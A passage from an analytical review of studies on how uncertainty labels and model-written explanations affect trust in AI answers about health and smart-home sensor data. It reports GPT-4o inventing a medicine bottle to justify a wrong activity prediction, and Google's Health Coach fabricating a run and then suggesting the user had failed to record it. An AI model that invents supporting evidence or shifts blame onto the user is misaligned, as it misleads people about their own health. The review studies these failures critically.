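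Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure readers about particular parts of an answer. Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so most of the text stays unshaded, and a reader may assume it has been verified. But a predictable word can still belong to a false claim. After "a short night's sleep", a model might assign "stress" a very high probability as the next word, which would leave the unsupported cause unmarked.

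The experiment does not isolate the effect of finer marking, because the three forms also differed in how the researchers obtained and displayed the uncertainty. The red shading could have mattered more than the focus on words. The researchers deliberately left the scores as current systems produce them, even where a wrong answer came with high confidence, so the results might differ for better calibrated scores. The rise in agreement only just reached statistical significance.

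The participants were also more sceptical than those in the 2024 experiment. When the answers had no marks, they agreed with 67 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent in Kim and colleagues' study, which used similar questions and the same share of wrong answers. Many said they checked because they had seen AI make mistakes before. Such readers overrely on AI less to begin with, so a label can't reduce their overreliance as much.

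### How a label can replace checking

The clearest effect of the step-level diagrams was that people checked answers less. They opened a link for 55.7 per cent of answers without marks and 31.8 per cent with the diagrams. Web searches fell from 34.2 to 24.7 per cent, and the share of answers for which people said they had relied on the AI rose from 67.5 to 74.3 per cent. It is uncertain how much link-clicking fell, because the paper's breakdown gives much lower rates for the diagram group, 12 per cent for right answers and 20 per cent for wrong ones.

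A simple model of the reader's choice shows how this could happen. Suppose that a reader thinks the answer has probability q of being wrong, that a check would reveal an error with probability s, and that catching an error is worth B. Checking is worth its cost C only if

q · s · B > C.

A label changes q. If a wrong answer comes with a low uncertainty score, the reader may skip the check that would have caught it. The diagram could also discourage checking, because reading arguments for and against a claim feels like examining it. But the same model wrote all the arguments, whereas a link can lead to information the model did not write.

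With the diagrams, people searched the web for 33.9 per cent of the wrong answers and 15.7 per cent of the right ones. Without marks, the average search rate was close to the first figure, so the searches people skipped were mostly about right answers. A useful label should have this effect, but it did not lead to better final answers. Searching may not have helped much with such hard questions. One participant who reported searching carefully and being very confident got only half of them right.

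People can also treat links as a substitute for checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72 per cent of answers but opened a link for only 31 to 35 per cent. Some seem to have read just the titles. Sohn (2025) points out that a citation can raise trust even when the source is irrelevant, and that people who check a mismatched source report much lower trust. A health app that shows "based on your sleep and activity data" under a claim about stress could raise trust in the same way, because the line looks like evidence for a cause the data do not show.

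### Explanations for and against an answer

A model can give reasons to doubt its answer instead of stating a level of doubt. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared this approach with more common kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five groups, to judge answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. They chose problems that most participants could not solve themselves, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment.

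A reasoning trace is the text that some models write before giving an answer. The other explanations were a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments on both sides:

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
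| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The full reasoning trace produced an equally large difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The summary also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Even their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3 per cent) and lowest with the two-sided one (40.9 per cent).

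Readers accepted wrong answers least often when shown the two-sided explanation, which matters most when acting on an error could do serious harm. But each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent is about that size and could easily be chance.

Participants accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but they judged only 56 per cent of answers correctly in the first case, compared with 67 per cent in the second. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones helped could therefore select for persuasiveness. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and other researchers in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources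 and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

For the low-step day, a two-sided account would give the short night as a reason to suspect stress, and the missing mood report and possible illness or travel as reasons for doubt. It would give the reader more information than "70%" but would also be longer, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises readers' confidence.

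### Narrated forecasts with models as the readers

An experiment on household electricity use comes closer to sensor data, but its readers were language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used a program that forecast a French household's weekly consumption from earlier weeks. A standard method calculated how much each input had contributed to the forecast, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the results into short narrations. The same two models then made all 2,730 judgments about the forecasts, with and without the narrations.

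The narrations did not reliably improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the models judged how far off a forecast was. Their accuracy was 45.0 per cent without a narration, 47.9 per cent with the right one and 45.8 per cent with one written for a different week, and these differences could be due to chance. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. The right narration reliably raised confidence, and the mismatched one raised it almost as much, which suggests that having an explanation affected confidence more than its content did.

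In another task, the researchers altered the earlier readings so that cold weeks looked low and warm weeks looked high, and had the program forecast from them. The judging models flagged 30 per cent of these forecasts as unreliable without a narration and 15 per cent with one. For forecasts from unaltered data, the narration slightly increased correct acceptance, from 95.0 to 98.3 per cent. The narrations therefore made the models more likely to accept forecasts in general, which did the most harm when the data were wrong. The narrations described the altered readings faithfully, much as GPT-5-nano explained an impossible night of sleep in the student audit.

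These results apply directly to products in which a second model checks the first one's explanation. They suggest the checker should see the data before the explanation. For human readers, they are only a reason to run a similar experiment with people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect people would be misled even more, because fluent text sways them easily. But a person who knows that the house is always cold in January might notice what the models missed. The researchers propose displaying a separate warning about unusual data before the narration, but they did not test it.

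### Helping readers choose what to check

Few readers will check every claim in a long answer. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same method to estimate how well the evidence supported a claim.

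Eighteen people used each display once, on different texts. They had to prepare a machine-written text for a teammate and could check only five items. The table gives averages:

| Outcome | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without errors, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgments on the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
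| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

People using U-Lens spent less time and effort and wasted fewer checks. Their judgments also improved, but that could be due to chance. They chose the tool's main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply obeying it. Some said the explanations helped them phrase a search or notice that a sentence contained several separate claims.

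The experiment could not show whether sentence labels are better than none, because everyone had some form of label. It also counted correct judgments only for the items people chose to check, so an error in an unmarked sentence did not affect the score. One participant said they would never verify a sentence the tool had left unmarked, and six worried about fragmented reading or a weaker grasp of the whole text. The tool therefore seems useful if it finds most errors, but its marks could draw attention away from the errors it misses.

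For sensor explanations, Mei and colleagues' approach has an advantage over a grade alone. If the sentence about stress is marked only "Low support", the reader has to work out what is wrong. A note such as "No stream records stress; do you remember how you felt?" identifies the problem and gives the reader a way to resolve at least part of it.

### When labels help and when they mislead

The best evidence that labels help is that people answered more accurately when the model expressed doubt in the first person. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which showing people a system's numerical confidence improved their performance. But Palod and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's real accuracy without improving their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar result when they matched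 the wording to the model's confidence.

Differences in what readers could do once they doubted an answer may explain much of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, and they did well on questions where they relied on searching. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could also search, but no form of marking made them more accurate, so being able to check is not enough if the scores are poor or the checks rarely settle the question.

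The lack of a gain in that experiment is weak evidence against labels, however, because the groups were small. Suppose that readers accept about 80 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. With four answers of each kind per person and 48 people per group, the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of roughly

½ · √(2 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 192) ≈ 0.033.

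An effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 9 points, to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected. If a label improved accuracy by 3 or 4 points, the improvement would usually have gone undetected. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would take about 640 people per group. These figures are only a guide, because the calculations treat all answers as independent.

The size of a label's effect on trust does not by itself show whether readers trust every answer less or have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trials that vary only the stated quality of the evidence, like those in public health, cannot distinguish the two because they contain no wrong claims for readers to reject. Kim, Villavicencio and Palod and their colleagues all could, because they included both right and wrong answers. But half of their answers were wrong, and testing the same label on a model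 that is right nine times out of ten could lead to the opposite conclusion about whether it helps.

A stronger design would compare real labels with the same labels shuffled at random among the answers. Both groups would see the same number of warnings, so a general loss of trust should affect them about equally. If readers with the real labels rejected more wrong answers and kept more right ones, the likely reason would be the information in the labels. Kim and colleagues placed doubt at random, so they in effect ran only the shuffled half of this experiment. A third group without labels would show whether real labels are better than none, and logs of searches and link clicks would show whether readers used the labels to decide what to check or to avoid checking.

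## People reading machine explanations of sensor data

The readers in the experiments above judged answers about medicine, science and trivia. Someone reading an explanation of sensor data from their own quiet day can check it against their memory, evidence that a search engine can't provide. But people seldom keep a record of such a day, and the explanation may influence what they remember.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues did not include human readers. Three other groups have shown people model-written accounts of health or home data, but none gave readers the same account with and without a confidence or adequacy label. So their studies can't measure a label's effect, but they do show what readers notice, miss and ask for in such accounts.

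### Readers with the charts in front of them

Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, gave a dashboard to 16 professionals who work in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling. It showed a year of computer-generated activity, sitting time, blood pressure and sleep data for invented patients. Each professional reviewed three patients with charts alone and three with charts and summaries written by a language model, and adjusted a draft exercise plan for each patient.

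| Average rating | Charts only | Charts and summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in own plan (1 to 5) | 4.27 | 4.38 |
| Workload (lower is easier) | 27.40 | 24.53 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 85.94 | 90.63 |

The differences in workload and usability could be due to chance, and confidence hardly changed. In interviews, though, 15 of the 16 participants said the summaries helped them cope with so much data. The study did not measure whether the plans were better.

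Given a summary, many people read it first and then looked at particular charts to confirm it, instead of starting by scanning all the charts. This saves time but checks less of the data. A reader who wants to confirm a statement about average sleep will look at the sleep chart and may never see a problem that the summary left out. One professional said they might skip the raw data altogether with the chat tool, which they tried afterwards.

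One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a patient a stage of high blood pressure when the readings were not within the cut-off points. The paper does not report how many summaries contained this error, so we can't tell how many readers missed it. The researchers' own check would probably have missed it too, because they checked averages, and a summary can give the right average but the wrong category. They compared the averages in 35 summaries with the true values and found a mean difference of 3.96 per cent and a median of 0.47 per cent.

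Participants rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5. Those who trusted a summary more were also more confident in their plan (a correlation of 0.46), and Pakianathan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reliance grew with trust. Each person supplied several ratings, so some of the correlation may come from people who rate everything highly. The correlation is also not evidence that the trust was misplaced, because most of the summaries' figures were close to the truth.

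When asked what they would change, one participant wanted a warning that the data might be wrong, and another wanted to click on a statement to see the chart behind it. Such a link is a claim-source label that the reader can test, and it would work well for a claim like an average of 6.7 hours of sleep. A third participant wanted the summaries to relate the data streams to each other, such as by noting that blood pressure was worse in a week with little exercise. A chart can confirm that the two happened in the same week, but not that one caused the other. A fourth participant seemed aware of this problem, and said they would trust AI with averages but probably not ask it for correlations.

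Expert readers sometimes want a model to speculate. Li and colleagues built the Vital Insight prototype for researchers who interpret other people's phone and watch data. In the last of three studies, 20 researchers worked both with and without the prototype's AI components, and found the work more satisfying when they had them. Satisfaction is a weak measure because a persuasive wrong answer can also satisfy readers. More usefully, the experts went back and forth between the plotted data and the model's inferences, and used each to question the other.

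In an example from the paper, an expert sees a low, steady heart rate at about 3 p.m., no movement and no phone use, and guesses that an older person is resting. Only a conversation from that morning, in which the person mentioned planning a nap, confirms the guess. One researcher told Li and colleagues that creative interpretations would be welcome as inspiration, because experts' own experience limits the explanations they think of. For a reader who will look for that conversation, "possibly napping (speculative)" is a useful lead worth keeping. A wearer who casually reads a one-sentence explanation is much less likely to follow it up.

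### Convincing reasons for wrong predictions

A smart home can record when the stove is on, when someone sits on a chair and when a drawer opens. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of explaining what a person in such a home was doing. In the first, a trained classifier called DeXAR predicted the activity, and simple rules turned the sensor events that mattered most into a sentence. In the second, GPT-4o wrote the explanation from the same prediction and events. In the third, GPT-4o made the prediction itself from all the sensor events and then explained it.

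The researchers recruited people online, kept the 247 who passed attention checks, and had them score the explanations from 1 to 5. They liked GPT-4o's explanations of DeXAR's predictions best, its explanations of its own predictions slightly less, and the rule-based sentences least. The first and second methods used identical evidence, so the raters' preference between them was for the writing.

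Every explanation in the survey concerned a correct prediction. The paper separately prints three cases in which DeXAR was wrong:

| What the person was doing | DeXAR's prediction | Evidence in the rule-based sentence | What GPT-4o made of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | Taking medicines | Hand gestures, in the dining room | The hands were probably holding a medicine bottle or a pill, in a room where people often take medication |
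| Eating | Clearing the table | Hand gestures while sitting on a dining chair | The hands were busy with the task, which the person did while seated |
| Preparing a hot meal | Taking medicines | Sitting on the living-room couch with the TV on | The TV suggests a relaxed setting in which someone might take medicines |

The rule-based sentences are easy to doubt because waving one's hands in a dining room is poor evidence of taking medicine. GPT-4o's version makes the connection seem stronger by adding a bottle that the data don't show, although its prompt included an instruction not to add inferences that the data don't directly support. The second rule of the bounded prompt in the student audit is similar. In the second case, the explanation presents the person sitting as evidence of clearing a table, when it should count as evidence against it.

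Fiori and colleagues conclude that overreliance is the main risk of such explanations. They infer this from the examples, since no rater saw a wrong prediction. The inference is reasonable because GPT-4o's explanations of DeXAR's predictions were much longer than the rule-based ones, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone made readers more confident. But the raters were judging a stranger's activities, whereas a resident would know whether they had been watching television.

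Activity recognition is a case where a developer could supply an accurate confidence label, because someone has recorded what the people were really doing. DeXAR's results on the test recordings varied greatly by activity. Its F1 score was 0.99 for watching TV and 0.43 for taking medicines, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the system's "taking medicines" predictions that are right, and recall is the share of real medicine-taking that it detects. A label should be based on precision, which cannot be calculated from F1 alone. An F1 score of 0.43 is consistent with any precision from 27 per cent (if recall is perfect) to 100 per cent (if recall is 27 per cent). A developer with the test recordings can calculate the precision and print, for instance, "predictions of this activity are right about half the time". This would warn the reader about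 the medicine bottle without changing GPT-4o's text.

The researchers suggest other remedies, including a second model that checks whether the data support each reason. They also observed that GPT-4o's explanations were shorter and, in their view, less convincing when GPT-4o itself had made the wrong prediction. They did not test either point on readers.

### Checking a reading against the body

In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Many compared the readings with how they felt when deciding whether to believe them. One believed reports of a bad night only on days when they felt tired. Another had learned that the device tracked exertion well during a run but gave strange values at rest. These rules are sensible, and the wearers worked them out without help from the manufacturer.

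People can check a reading against how they feel only when it measures something they can sense, such as a racing heart, and not the share of the night spent in deep sleep. Meng and colleagues also point out that bodily sensations can be delayed, ambiguous or misleading, in which case comparing them with a reading can reinforce an error as easily as correct it. Their interviewees recalled past experiences, mostly of numbers, charts and alerts rather than written explanations, and the researchers did not test the devices' accuracy.

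A reading can also change how the wearer feels. Lee and Calvo suggest that a watch's false alert about high stress could worry the wearer, raising their heart rate and making the next reading appear to confirm the first. They consider the risk greater when the message arrives unasked, perhaps in a busy or anxious moment, than when the wearer has opened the app to ask a question. This is an argument about design, and they report no data from users. To test it, researchers would need to give people randomly chosen readings and then ask how they feel, because a correlation between readings and feelings may only mean that the readings are right.

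If an explanation does influence memory, the wearer's agreement with it is worth less. The illustrative figures for the low-step day gave a 39 per cent probability of stress, which rose to 79 per cent if the person then reported having been stressed. Those figures assumed that people report stress on 86 per cent of stressed days and 14 per cent of other days. Suppose that the person first reads "Stress drained your energy", and that this turns half of the answers that would have been "no" into "yes". The person would then report stress on 93 per cent of stressed days and 57 per cent of others, so

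odds of stress = 0.64 × 0.93 / 0.57 ≈ 1.04, and the probability is about 51 per cent.

The same "yes" is now almost no evidence that the model's explanation is right. A developer who counted such answers as evidence would also overestimate how often the explanations were right.

The remedy is for the app to ask the wearer before it interprets the data. It would show the neutral notice that Lee and Calvo favour, "heightened arousal detected", and then let the wearer choose among exercise, a meeting, excitement, anxiety or something else. The list can also influence the answer, so it should probably include "I don't know". On the low-step day, the app would report the step count, ask how the person had felt, and only then write about possible causes.

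Lee and Calvo also propose that the app switch to vaguer figures and more tentative wording when it detects possible anxiety in the wearer. But the app would have to detect that anxiety from the same signals whose interpretation is in doubt. Siepe and colleagues found that a watch's stress score barely tracked the stress students reported, so an app that relied on such a score would often switch at the wrong times.

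Meng and colleagues' interviewees judged a device by its price, brand and appearance before they had much experience with it. Once they were using it, they also took busy displays as a sign of quality. One suspected that the data from a previous device, which displayed only a heart rate, were made up. The same person trusted a newer device with curves and segmented graphs, but admitted being unable to explain what the graphics meant. Another thought the words "AI sleep analysis" made a product more advanced.

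An uncertainty label, such as a percentage or a coloured bar beside each claim, is also a sign of analysis, so some wearers might trust an explanation more because it has a confidence score, whatever the score is. A plain sentence such as "you wore the watch for 9 of 24 hours" carries less of that risk.

A company that reports every gap in its sensor data could look worse to customers than one that hides the gaps. One interviewee said that repeated disconnections made them reluctant to trust the device's data fully, which is partly reasonable because a disconnected sensor may lose readings. Meng and colleagues nonetheless recommend showing how well the sensor is touching the skin, how long the person wore it and when confidence is low. They want this information beside the graph or alert, where people make their judgements, instead of in a manual.

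### What two reviewers noticed

In May 2026, shortly before Google released its Health Coach, reviewer Will Sattelberg found that the coach had based a day's advice on a run he never took. His later review, 9to5Google's *Fitbit Air is a near-perfect fitness tracker*, puts the run at six miles, and Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* puts it at five. According to Android Authority, when he objected, the coach's reply admitted that the run was made up but also suggested that he might have failed to record it.

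That suggestion is more troubling than the claim that he ran. Devices do fail to record exercise, so it is plausible, and it blames the wearer for the lack of evidence. Sattelberg was certain that he had not run, but someone less sure, reading about a short walk three weeks earlier, might have accepted the claim.

Over the next two weeks he also found 15 minutes of kickboxing that had never happened, and the coach's replies no longer reflected workouts it had discussed earlier. The device recorded lawn-mowing as cycling, and the coach still called it a "ride" after he corrected the entry. The app's readiness score, which combines sleep with variation in heart rate, often didn't match how he felt. He had some of his best workouts on "low" days, and wanted the app to ask him a question each morning before it produced the score.

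All of these errors concern things he could remember or feel. Reviews will report many such errors and few invented causes, because a wearer who reads that stress ruined a workout has no clear memory to check that claim against. A lack of complaints about causes is therefore poor evidence that the causes are right.

In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking an early version of ChatGPT Health to grade his heart health from ten years of Apple Watch data. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and considered his risk of a heart attack very low. The grade rose to D after Fowler connected his medical records, and it varied between F and B when he repeated the question. Anthropic's Claude gave him grades from C to B−. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings.

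When ChatGPT gave Fowler a D, it relied heavily on his watch's estimate of how much oxygen his body can use during exercise, although by then it also had his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. Independent researchers have found that such estimates are 13 per cent too low on average. Fowler also noticed that his resting heart rate had jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests that the measurements had changed rather than his heart. ChatGPT treated these jumps as information about his health.

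The chatbot described the weakness of its evidence only after Fowler questioned the grade, and by then he had already become frightened and gone for a run. It called the grade a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". This is a fair evidence-adequacy label, and it should have appeared beside the F.

Any user can check an answer by asking again, as Fowler did. Grades that range from F to B on the same data are a clear sign that none deserves much trust, although a steady grade would not have proved accuracy. He was happier with narrower requests, such as plotting his data or comparing his activity before and after he had children. Those requests were about changes that the watch had recorded.

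Each of these accounts comes from one person, and neither shows how often such errors occur. Both also concern early versions of the service. OpenAI released a redesigned version with newer models across the United States in July 2026.

### Notices in current products

The makers' own pages contain general warnings. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and it advises people to check important details against the original source. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, as of the end of November 2026, adds that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The July 2026 version of Google's help page for the Health Coach similarly says that the coach "is AI and can make mistakes".

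Neither help page describes labels showing the confidence, adequacy or source of individual claims. The apps could have features that the pages leave out, and the models may express doubt in their prose. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.5 Instant model has become better at explaining uncertainty and asking for missing context.

A general warning applies equally to every sentence. On the low-step day, it would cast as much doubt on the count of 2,100 steps as on the claim of stress, so it could not help the reader decide which to believe. The constant 70 per cent label in the earlier ten-claim example has the same problem.

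ChatGPT users can open a menu to see whether Apple Health or its Android counterpart, Health Connect, has finished syncing, and OpenAI's help page explains that some apps' own scores may not transfer. The sync status would reveal a broken connection, but not that the watch had spent the afternoon on its charger, because a stream with a six-hour gap can still finish syncing. The status is also in a settings menu, where few people will look while reading about their day.

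Google's coach and ChatGPT both send explanations that users haven't asked for. Google's coach sends a morning message about how well the user slept and how ready they are for the day, and an evening recap of how their body responded to their activities. ChatGPT can send an update when it detects a new trend, and users can also tap a chart to get a written explanation without typing a question. A morning message about poor sleep may reach people before they have noticed how they feel, which removes the chance to ask them how they feel before they read it.

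Users can correct some of the data these products store. They can tell the coach to change yesterday's run from 5.3 miles to 4.7, or tell ChatGPT that they no longer take a medicine. But a wearer who disagrees with an explanation such as "Stress kept you from your normal routine" has no stored value to change and can only argue with the chatbot.
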